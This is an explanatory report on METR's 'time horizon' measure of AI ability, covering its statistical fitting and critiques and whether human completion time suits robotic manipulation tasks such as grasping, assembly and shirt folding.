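# Human completion time as a measure of difficulty for physical and robotic tasks

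## How task length in human time came to measure AI ability

Human completion time is the time a suitably skilled person takes to finish a task. Since 2025, researchers have used it to measure AI ability. They time people on a set of tasks, run an AI system on the same tasks, and report the length of task the system can manage. One model manages four-minute tasks, for example, and a later one manages two-hour tasks. The practice developed around software. It is far from clear that the measure suits robots and self-driving cars, although it is a natural one to try because they have no comparable common unit. A person takes three seconds to pick a coin off a table and ten minutes to mop a floor, but picking up the coin may be harder for a machine.

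### METR's proposal

The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) begins by criticizing benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers usually use to compare models. Many benchmarks consist of artificial questions, and the makers of some keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which skews any comparison with people. Models also reach top marks on each new benchmark faster than on the last, so a single benchmark can rarely measure both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025. The time a person needs to complete a task has no built-in upper limit.

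Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of measuring AI ability by how long tasks take humans. METR added the measurements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-examination of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point to a similar approach in education, the Lexile Framework for reading, which also ties an abstract ability score to something outside the test.

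The team assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds, 97 take between a minute and thirty hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A person needs about three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another.

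METR then paid professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks and timed their attempts. The paper uses more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of a single slow one. For attempts of 10 and 40 minutes, the geometric mean is 20 minutes, while the ordinary average is 25. This method excludes failed attempts, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures would raise the AI systems' results by 28 to 47%. The choice of people matters even more. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

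Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark at a human level of performance.

### The formula

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to that fall, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, it reads:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

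Here p is the probability that the system succeeds at a task, and t is the task's human completion time. The system's time horizon, h, is the human completion time at which p is one half. The slope, β, sets how steeply p falls as t rises. METR measured t by timing people, while h and β come from fitting the curve to the system's successes and failures.

The logarithms are to base 2, so the inner bracket is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. For a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and p = 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the exponent is +1.2 and p = 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 0.55.

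The slope deserves as much attention as the horizon but rarely gets it. The two imaginary systems below both have a one-hour horizon.

| Human completion time of the task | Predicted success, β = 0.6 | Predicted success, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 77% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 31% |

Task length predicts failure well for the system with the steeper slope but poorly for the other, which fails nearly a quarter of one-minute tasks and completes nearly a third of those that take a person two working days. If the slope were zero, length would not predict success, and if it were negative, longer tasks would be easier. METR's software tasks as a whole show neither pattern, but the formula allows both for a robot.

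The slope also determines how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The one-hour system succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks if β = 0.6, but only on tasks of about 30 seconds if β = 0.2. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69, so the example's 0.6 is realistic for software. METR's original method gives each model its own slope, but Nguyen and Fithian confirmed METR's earlier finding that a single slope for all models predicts unseen results better. If all models do share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, and both horizons give the same ranking.

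At 99% reliability, the formula gives the one-hour system a horizon of about 18 seconds, though this figure is calculated rather than measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. In software, a 50% success rate is often tolerable because a programmer can discard a bad attempt and run the model again, but a car that fails at a junction cannot retry it.

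### How to read a horizon

If a model has a two-hour horizon, its 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is largely an average over tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, rather than an even chance on each one, and human completion time does not separate the two groups. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

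A horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a person, not by how long a system works without human help. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under two hours. METR also does not add up the lengths of repeated tasks, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, a robot that folds shirts through an eight-hour shift has done a short task many times, which does not give it an eight-hour horizon.

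METR's suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. Most real work is messier, and METR found that AI systems do worse on its messier tasks than on tidy ones of equal length.

### The software horizon in late 2026

On the 2025 suite, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and the company's o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days over those six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and suspected that the pace had increased since 2024.

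By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, reasonably declined to take that number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. METR had already enlarged it to 228 tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of these had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

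METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The measure for the longest tasks is therefore increasingly someone's judgement of how long a person would need.

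The same update shows how much AI performance depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data on work that OpenAI and Google staff gave their models. In Faisal's summary of Naam's figures, the workplace horizons at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. These ratios call for caution because Naam reconstructed the METR-style figures from a combined index of many benchmarks rather than from timed tasks, and because workplace requests may include some that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. Even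 a much smaller gap would matter, since both sets of figures concern computer work.

### Some terms from robotics

Applying the measure to robots requires a few more terms. Manipulation means handling objects, which includes grasping, moving, folding and inserting them, and using tools. A robot policy is the program, usually a trained model, that turns what a robot senses into movements. A robot foundation model is a policy trained on data from many tasks, which engineers often then adapt to a single task. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, either to record examples for training or to get the work done.

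Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. It matters for any comparison with human times because METR times people who know their trade but have never seen the particular task. A robot that has practised thousands of times with one shirt on one table has an advantage over a person handed an unfamiliar shirt, so comparing them makes the robot look more capable than it is.

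### Ranking, comparing and tracking

People use human completion time for three jobs, and they tend to run them together.

The most modest use of human completion time is to rank tasks within one domain. An engineer whose robot manages one-minute manipulation tasks may want to infer that it will do worse on ten-minute ones. This requires longer tasks to be generally harder for the robot, so β must be positive and large enough to notice. Any numbers that put the tasks in the right order would work as well as minutes.

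Time horizons in different domains can be compared as measures of ability only if a minute of human work marks the same difficulty in each. For example, a horizon of a week in software and two minutes in manipulation, even if both were measured accurately, would show that AI is far less able at manipulation only if the people timed in each domain were equally skilled and prepared, and the tasks equally tidy. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but different absolute horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The level of a horizon is also less certain than its trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and another, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

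Growth estimates are less sensitive to some errors in human times, because an error that multiplies every time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a doubling time measures growth in ability only if every doubling of task length is an equal step in ability, whether from one minute to two minutes or from one week to two weeks. This is the strongest assumption of all because it concerns the spacing of the entire scale.

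Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human completion time. They fitted a flexible curve instead and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. When a model's horizon grows quickly within the flat range, the growth overstates how much the model has improved.

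## When length predicts difficulty and when it does not

Among METR's software tasks, longer tasks tend to be harder. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over all models, although tasks of equal length still differ widely in difficulty. This relationship need not hold for other kinds of tasks. The usual explanation is that longer tasks have more steps and so more chances to fail. If that is right, length should predict difficulty when the steps are similar, but may not when they differ.

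### A task as a chain of steps

If a system must get all n steps of a task right, and each step fails independently with probability q, its chance of finishing the task is (1 − q)ⁿ. When each step is 99% reliable, the system finishes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and under 1% of five-hundred-step tasks. If every step takes a person about the same time, human completion time is roughly proportional to the number of steps.

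Making the steps smaller and smaller turns this into a smooth curve. Let m be the average amount of human work, in minutes, that a system gets through before it fails. Cut a task with human completion time t into n equal pieces, each of which fails with probability t/(nm). The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − t/(nm))ⁿ, and as n grows this approaches

S(t) = exp(−t/m)

where S(t) is the chance of completing the task. The failure rate is constant: a system that has survived 50 minutes' worth of work is as likely to fail in the next minute's worth as it was in the first. Setting S(t) to one half gives t = m·ln 2, or about 0.69m, which is the system's half-life. A system that averages 87 minutes of human work before failing has a half-life of one hour, and this half-life is also its 50% time horizon.

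Toby Ord proposed this model for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is treated as a single task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each further nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

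METR's logistic curve has a second adjustable number, its slope, and falls more gently than Ord's constant-rate curve at long task lengths. For a system with a one-hour horizon, Ord's curve gives 84% success on 15-minute tasks, 6% on four-hour tasks and one chance in 65,000 on 16-hour tasks. METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 77%, 23% and 8%. Ord drew the constant-rate curve over METR's results for six AI agents and judged that it fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. This is some evidence for the constant-rate curve, since it has one fewer number to adjust, but Ord had not yet run a formal statistical comparison.

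### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), in which s sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k = 1, rises during the task if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. He found k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Because of this work, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as the task proceeds.

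The evidence does not favor one curve, though. Hamilton's Weibull curve fit better than the logistic for seven models and worse for seven. The two curves nearly coincide where data are plentiful, but they diverge widely for very short tasks or very high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of that under the logistic.

A deeper problem with reading failure rates off such curves is that they compare different tasks, never the same task at two lengths. Suppose that half the tasks in a suite have a half-life of ten hours for some system and the other half have a half-life of ten minutes. The system then succeeds on 74% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. Success drops quickly and then levels off, as if the system became less likely to fail the longer it worked. But the failure rate is constant within each group, and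 by the one-hour mark nearly all the successes come from the easy group. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that a logistic or Weibull horizon curve, however well measured, can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Repeated runs help show whether a system with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks has an even chance at each task or always solves the same half. Two runs at the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. The data lean toward the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's runs at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if METR's curve were right and the runs were independent.

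Using this kind of agreement, Zhao found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the estimates suggest that the risk rises, but they depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Task difficulty growing faster than human completion time would also produce the same estimates.

A cleaner experiment lengthens one task and changes nothing else. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs across 36 combinations of model and task. The chain model, which assumes a constant chance of failure per step, fit best in 28 combinations. In the others, success stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then collapsed. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. The chain model therefore does well when an experimenter builds the task from similar steps, but those conditions favour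 it.

### When one step dominates

The chain argument assumes that one failed step ruins the whole task. A hundred steps at 98% each give a 13% chance of success, but if the system notices every failure and gets one more try at the step, the chance rises to 96%. On software tasks, newer models seem better at recovering from failed steps. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause and found that in 12 of 31 GPT-4 failures, the model had kept repeating an action that did not work, compared with two of 32 for OpenAI's later o1. A robot can often pick up a dropped towel and try again, but it cannot retry a step if it has dropped and broken the glass it needs.

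The argument also holds only if the risk of failure is spread fairly evenly over the time a person would spend, and this is the condition physical tasks are least likely to meet. For example, a task with a hundred six-second steps takes a person ten minutes, and a machine that is 99.9% reliable at each step completes it about 90% of the time. Another task might have a single step that takes a person three seconds and that the machine gets right half the time. The first task is 200 times as long but far easier for the machine. Adding the three-second step to the ten-minute task hardly changes its length but halves the machine's success rate, to about 45%.

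In this example, one hard step lowers the chance of success as much as 693 easy ones, which amount to 69 minutes of work. Testing the machine only on easy steps would give a time horizon of over an hour. That figure would be correct for those tasks, but the machine would still fail half the time at something a person does in three seconds.

When the individual risks are small, the chance of success is roughly exp(−R), where R is the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. Human completion time is the sum of the steps' durations. Length predicts difficulty to the extent that the two sums rise together. They can do so even when a few steps account for nearly all the risk. If a hard step occurs about once every ten minutes, an hour-long task contains about six of them and is harder than a ten-minute one. But if every task contains exactly one hard step, the time spent on the other steps has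 almost no effect on difficulty.

Failures on short tasks also distort the horizon. METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The distortion could be much larger for a machine that often fails at short tasks, since Opus 4.6 does so only occasionally.

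### Offset, weak slope and reversal

Length can mislead in three distinct ways, which do different amounts of damage.

An *offset* exists between two domains when tasks in one are harder for a system than equally long tasks in the other, but length still predicts difficulty within each. In METR's formula, the slope β is clearly positive in both domains, but the horizon h differs.

A domain has a *weak slope* (β close to zero) when task length is a poor predictor of which tasks a system will fail.

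A *reversal* occurs when the tasks that take people less time are the harder ones for the machine, which makes β negative.

The success rates below are invented. They follow METR's formula, with a horizon of 64 minutes and a slope of 0.6 in the comparison domain.

| Human completion time | Comparison domain | Offset (h = 1 min, β = 0.6) | Weak slope (h = 4 min, β = 0.1) | Reversal (h = 4 min, β = −0.4) |
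|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 99% | 77% | 60% | 17% |
| 1 minute | 97% | 50% | 55% | 31% |
| 4 minutes | 92% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 minutes | 77% | 8% | 45% | 69% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 3% | 40% | 83% |

With an offset, human completion time still ranks tasks within a domain and can still track improvement there. If both horizons double, both sets of success rates have improved by the same step. But the horizons cannot be used to compare ability between domains, because the ratio of 64 between them does not measure how much less able the system is in one domain than in the other. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use, in which a model works from what is on the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and names poor perception as one cause. That looks like an offset, although a gap between horizons does not by itself show that length ranks the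 tasks within each domain.

When the slope is weak, length does none of the three jobs well. It ranks tasks correctly on average but is close to useless for comparing any two particular tasks, since a 64-minute task is only 20 percentage points less likely to succeed than a 15-second one. The horizon also becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in success rate. In the weak-slope column, raising success on four-minute tasks from 50% to 55% quadruples the horizon, from four minutes to 16. The same improvement in the odds of success would lengthen the comparison domain's horizon by only about a quarter, so a chart of horizons would show far more progress in the first domain than in the second.

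If the relationship reverses, so that tasks that take people longer are easier for the system, completion time still ranks tasks by difficulty, but in reverse order. Comparison and tracking based on h no longer work, because h is now the length *above* which the system usually succeeds, and it gets shorter as the system improves.

An offset between domains can be mistaken for a reversal. In the table, the system completes 77% of 16-minute tasks in the comparison domain but only 50% of one-minute tasks in the offset domain. If a pooled sample took mostly short tasks from the offset domain and mostly long tasks from the comparison domain, short tasks would appear harder, even though longer tasks are harder within each domain. Similarly, a robot that can mop a floor but fumbles a coin does not establish a reversal, because mopping and picking up small objects may be two domains with an offset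 between them. Distinguishing an offset from a reversal would require testing a range of task lengths within each domain.

### METR's test, and two cases that failed it

METR used the slope, β, to decide where a time horizon makes sense. When it extended its method beyond its own software suite, it excluded domains in which most models had a β below 0.25. At that value, the odds of failure are multiplied by 1.28 with each doubling of task length, since exp(0.25) = 1.28. A system with a one-hour horizon and a slope of exactly 0.25 would fail nearly one in five of the tasks that take a person a minute. The cutoff is a convention, since slopes of 0.24 and 0.26 hardly differ, but it provides a way to test the central assumption that longer tasks are harder. The rule also detects reversals, because a negative β is below 0.25, but it does not detect offsets.

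One case where length predicted difficulty poorly was video understanding, in which a model answers questions about a video. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found only a low correlation between the length of the video and the models' success.

SWE-Lancer is a set of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, with the amounts clients paid for them. A job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need, and the work resembles the software tasks on which METR's measure works well. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, wrote in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that he still did not know why.

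Neither case is clear evidence against human completion time, because neither measured it. Both used proxies, video length and price, and a poor proxy can hide a real relationship. The cases do show that the relationship disappears easily, even in paid programming, a field close to METR's own.

A much larger study supports the same conclusion, using a measure closer to human completion time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based job tasks and to say how long each task takes. The log-odds of an acceptable answer fell by 0.27 for a tenfold increase in length, or about 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's cutoff. At the average success rate of 60%, AI was only 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed on a task ten times as long. Roughly half of the occupational groups showed no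 statistically detectable relationship between length and success. The same kind of regression on METR's data gave a slope four times as steep.

Errors in workers' time estimates could explain part of the difference in slope, because these estimates are rougher than timed attempts and errors in the times flatten a slope. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which they consider implausible. Fitting each model separately did not remove the difference either.

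Mertens and colleagues suggest that a difference in the work itself may matter more. METR's software and research tasks are relatively deterministic, while the job tasks are more open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge and skills. They also show how a chain of steps could make slopes differ between kinds of work, though this is only one possible interpretation and their results do not depend on it. If the number of steps that must all go right grows as Tᵞ, where T is the task's length, then the slope is proportional to γ. When γ is large, long tasks contain many more of these critical steps than short ones and success falls steeply, whereas when γ is near zero, long tasks contain barely more and the extra hours add little risk. Their data imply that the length of task that models can manage at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. They prefer to report the change in success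 rates, because a nearly flat curve that shifts up slightly yields a very short doubling time with almost no gain in what the models can do.

Nguyen and Fithian give two possible explanations for a weak slope. The difficulty of the tasks may be hard to predict from any feature, or some other feature may predict it better than human time does. They single out robotics as a field where the choice of predictor matters a great deal and where human time may not be the best one.

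---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S9, the Substack copy of METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, because the refusal of the metr.org copy seems to cover the same text at another address, and the researcher left that decision to you. The CG-Bench run and METR's explanation of the video result are missing as a result. The β < 0.25 rule and the use of video length come from your brief. If you clear the page, I can add the missing material.

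## What a person's time on a physical task measures

The human completion time of a physical task includes thinking, moving and waiting, and counts a minute of each equally. Someone who fixes a software bug spends nearly all of the time reading, thinking and typing, but someone who glues the handle back on a mug also walks to a cupboard, squeezes a tube and waits. The times below are invented but plausible for the mug.

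| Part of the job | Time |
|---|---|
| Working out which way the handle goes | 10 seconds |
| Fetching the glue | 20 seconds |
| Spreading the glue and fitting the handle | 30 seconds |
| Waiting for the glue to set | 10 minutes |

A gluing job takes a person 11 minutes, ten of which are spent waiting for the glue to set. With a glue that sets in one minute, the job would take two minutes. METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6, would then predict more than four times the odds of success, even though a robot would have to do exactly the same handling.

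Waiting is the easiest part of a person's time to dismiss as a measure of difficulty, because a machine can wait as well as a person can, and the only skill is noticing when to stop. The exception is when someone has to act quickly at the end of the wait, as a cook does when milk is about to boil over. Industrial engineers also add a rest allowance to the times they set for workers, which machines don't need because they don't get tired.

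An extra minute of walking down a corridor adds a minute to a person's time on a task but very little risk that a robot will fail. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviewed what robots could do and found navigation in commercial use, while most handling of objects remained in the lab. Its main explanation is tolerance for error: a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Stairs and heavy doors would add more risk than a corridor.

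Thinking takes up little of the time a person spends on a physical task. In laboratory tests, the time people need to choose grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and most everyday handling of objects involves few conscious choices. For a robot, deciding which way a handle goes requires recognition and planning, which general language and vision models can help with. Rivière and Denain note that Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose. So when a physical task is hard because of the thinking involved, tests of software ability may already measure part of the difficulty.

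The remaining 30 seconds are handling. Timing only the handling, without the waiting and travel, would be a fairer measure, but it would still work only if handling that takes people longer is also harder for the machine.

### Time and difficulty for the human hand

For people, at least, harder handling does take longer. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts had people tap a stylus back and forth between two metal plates, and found that a simple formula predicted their speed:

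MT = a + b·log₂(2D/W)

MT is the movement time, D the distance to the center of the target, and W the target's width along the direction of movement. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to people's measured times. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits, and each extra bit adds b seconds to the movement time.

Suppose a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.1 seconds per bit. For a target 32 cm away and 4 cm wide, 2D/W is 16, which is 4 bits, so the movement takes 0.5 seconds. If the target is 2.5 mm wide, 2D/W is 256, which is 8 bits, so the movement takes 0.9 seconds. Making the target one-sixteenth as wide therefore adds 0.4 seconds. People hit the smaller target by moving fast and imprecisely at first, then slowing down to correct their aim.

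A machine might move once, without looking again, and miss the center by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 mm. It would hit the wide target more than 99.9% of the time and the narrow one about 20% of the time. A factory robot that repeats its movements to within a fraction of a millimeter would hit both every time, as long as the targets stayed in place. Narrowing the target adds less than half a second to the person's time, but it makes the imprecise machine miss most of the time and makes no difference to the factory robot. Fitts's law therefore measures difficulty for a system that can see and correct its own errors.

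Even among people, completion times are comparable only at similar error rates, because anyone can finish faster by accepting more mistakes. A waiter's speed at clearing tables doesn't show that the task is easy if he breaks a glass every night.

Besides distance and width, the size of the surface available to the fingers affects a person's time: people take longer to grasp objects that offer less of it. Coats, Holt and colleagues took this established finding as their starting point for a study in which people lifted wooden blocks off a table.

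Industrial engineers have put such effects into tables. The best-known system, Methods-Time Measurement (MTM), dates from the 1940s. Engineers filmed skilled workers at the Westinghouse Brake and Signal Corporation at 16 frames a second and split the work into basic motions such as reach, grasp, move, position and release. Planners add up the times for these motions to predict how long a job should take, without using a stopwatch. A 1949 Cornell University study closely reproduced the original times, but a later experiment with 40 students did not.

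The times for individual motions are short, and they increase when an object is harder to grasp or place. The MTM Association's *MTM-1 Data Card* (2019) lists 0.07 seconds for grasping an object that lies by itself, excluding the reach toward it, and 0.46 seconds for grasping a very small object that the worker has to find among others jumbled together. Placing a symmetrical, easily handled part in a loose fit takes 0.2 seconds, and placing an awkward, asymmetrical part in a tight fit takes 1.9 seconds. In the association's *MTM-2 datacard* (2021), which covers a simplified version of the system, getting an object from up to 30 cm away takes 0.5 seconds with one grasping motion and 0.8 seconds with more than one.

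The tables rank the motions sensibly by difficulty for a hand, but the differences in time are a poor measure of how much harder one motion is than another. One walking pace takes 0.54 seconds, so four paces add more time to a job than the hardest placement in the table. A planner needs these times to work out how many workers to hire, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a robot will succeed in inserting the part.

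Some of the time also comes from the limits of the human body. Under the MTM rules, moving an object 30 cm takes about half a second if it is light and about 1.2 seconds if it puts a 20 kg load on the hand. A strong enough robot arm isn't slowed by the extra weight. Rivière and Denain describe Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a commercial robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do.

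### Separate tables for hands and robots

Factories had to choose between manual and machine assembly long before anyone measured AI ability in hours of human work. One widely used method comes from the engineers Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst, whose work on "design for assembly" began in the 1970s. HKUST's *Design For Manufacturing/Assembly (DFM, DFA, DFMA)* explains that a designer first chooses how the product will be assembled, based on the number of parts made each year. Manual assembly suits fewer than about a thousand parts, dedicated high-speed machines suit more than a million, and robots may suit the range in between. The designer then analyzes the product with that choice in mind.

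To estimate the time for assembly by hand, the designer gives each part a handling code and an insertion code, then looks up the seconds for each. In the HKUST notes' example, a small pneumatic piston, the spring takes 1.84 seconds to handle and 1.5 to insert, the cover takes 2.36 and 6.5, and each of the two screws takes 1.8 and 8. The whole piston takes about 44 seconds to assemble (the notes give 41, but the entry for the screws seems to contain a multiplication error). A redesign without screws takes 13 seconds.

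Boothroyd and Dewhurst already had a detailed table of human times, but they evidently did not think they could use it to judge difficulty for robots. *Computer Analysis of Product Designs for Robot Assembly* (Dewhurst and Boothroyd, 1986) presented software specifically for identifying difficulties in robot assembly. The textbook by Boothroyd, Dewhurst and Knight classifies the features that make parts difficult to handle and insert by hand, by high-speed machine and by robot, and *Assembly Automation and Product Design* (Boothroyd, 2005) provides coding systems for all three.

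The piston's spring is one of the quickest parts for a person to fit, at 3.34 seconds in total, but springs can be hard for a machine to feed. Springs with open ends hook into one another when they lie loose in a box, so the HKUST notes recommend closed ends. Engineer on a Disk, a set of online design notes, explains that tangled or nested parts often need a person to separate them and greatly reduce the success of an automatic feeder. The screws take a person the longest to fit, but factories routinely automate driving a screw into a known hole.

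*Design for Robotic Assembly* (Sprovieri, 2023) collects similar advice from robot and gripper makers. Flexible parts need special grippers and fixtures, and are harder to feed. Parts that vary slightly in size cause trouble, as do parts that look the same on both sides if a camera has to tell which side is up. Many assembly robots effectively have one hand, so they cannot hold a part and a tool at once. The gripper maker SCHUNK considers even one bad grip in a hundred a failure.

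Most of the small adjustments a worker makes during a task add very little to the completion time. Assembly Magazine's *Making the Transition from Manual to Robotic Assembly* (2005) warned that people can often make a part fit even when it is slightly out of specification, so engineers must find out exactly what the workers are doing before bringing in a robot.

This evidence is limited because it mostly concerns robots that engineers programmed for one job. A modern robot policy that has learned from many examples can cope with more variation. The evidence also mixes difficulty with cost, since a special fixture may solve the problem but be too expensive. Looking at some brief acts in detail helps show what remains difficult for a learned policy.

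### Grasping an unfamiliar object

A person takes about half a second to reach for and grasp an unfamiliar object on a table. *The reach-to-grasp movement in infants later diagnosed with autism spectrum disorder* includes a scale for rating skilled reaching that divides the act into parts: the eyes find the object before the arm moves, the hand takes the shortest path, the fingers open over the target, and the eyes leave it when the fingers make contact. After contact, the person relies mostly on touch.

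A robot first has to find the object's outline in its camera images. It can't see the back of the object, where one finger often has to go, so it has to guess the shape there. It then needs two places to press that are roughly opposite each other, within the gripper's reach, and far enough from any edge that the fingers don't slide off.

Picking up an object also requires the right grip force. Two fingers that each press with force N from opposite sides can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object. A 300-gram cup weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ drops to 0.2, each finger needs at least 7.5 newtons. Always pressing hard is fine for a steel cup but will crush a paper one. Neither friction nor weight is visible; a closed carton, for example, looks the same full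 or empty.

People don't need to know in advance how hard to grip an object, because they can start to lift it, feel it slip, and tighten their grip before it falls. A robot without touch sensors has to detect the slip with a camera or choose a safe force in advance. The robot can try again if its fingers close on air and the object stays put, but not if it spills a cup or pushes it off the table.

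The roboticist evjang recalls in *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020) that Google's robotics teams took two to three years to build a system that could grasp almost any object using a camera. The MTM tables list 0.07 seconds for a person to make the simplest kind of grasp.

### Folding a shirt from a heap

Cloth is also difficult because its shape takes many numbers to describe. A rigid object's position and orientation take only six numbers, three for each. Even a crude model of a crumpled shirt that tracks a 30 by 30 grid of points on the cloth needs 2,700 numbers, and lifting one corner can change most of them.

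A person pulls a shirt out of a heap of laundry, works out whether it is inside out, finds the shoulders, shakes it, lays it flat and folds it, all in well under a minute. Much of what the task depends on is hidden. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that a sleeve may be underneath another garment, or a pair of trousers twisted around a towel. A robot has to move the cloth to find out, and each movement creates a new arrangement to interpret.

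The robot must control small forces, pulling hard enough to flatten a crease without dragging the shirt out of its other gripper. It must also detect whether it is holding one layer of cloth or two, which a person can feel but a camera often can't show.

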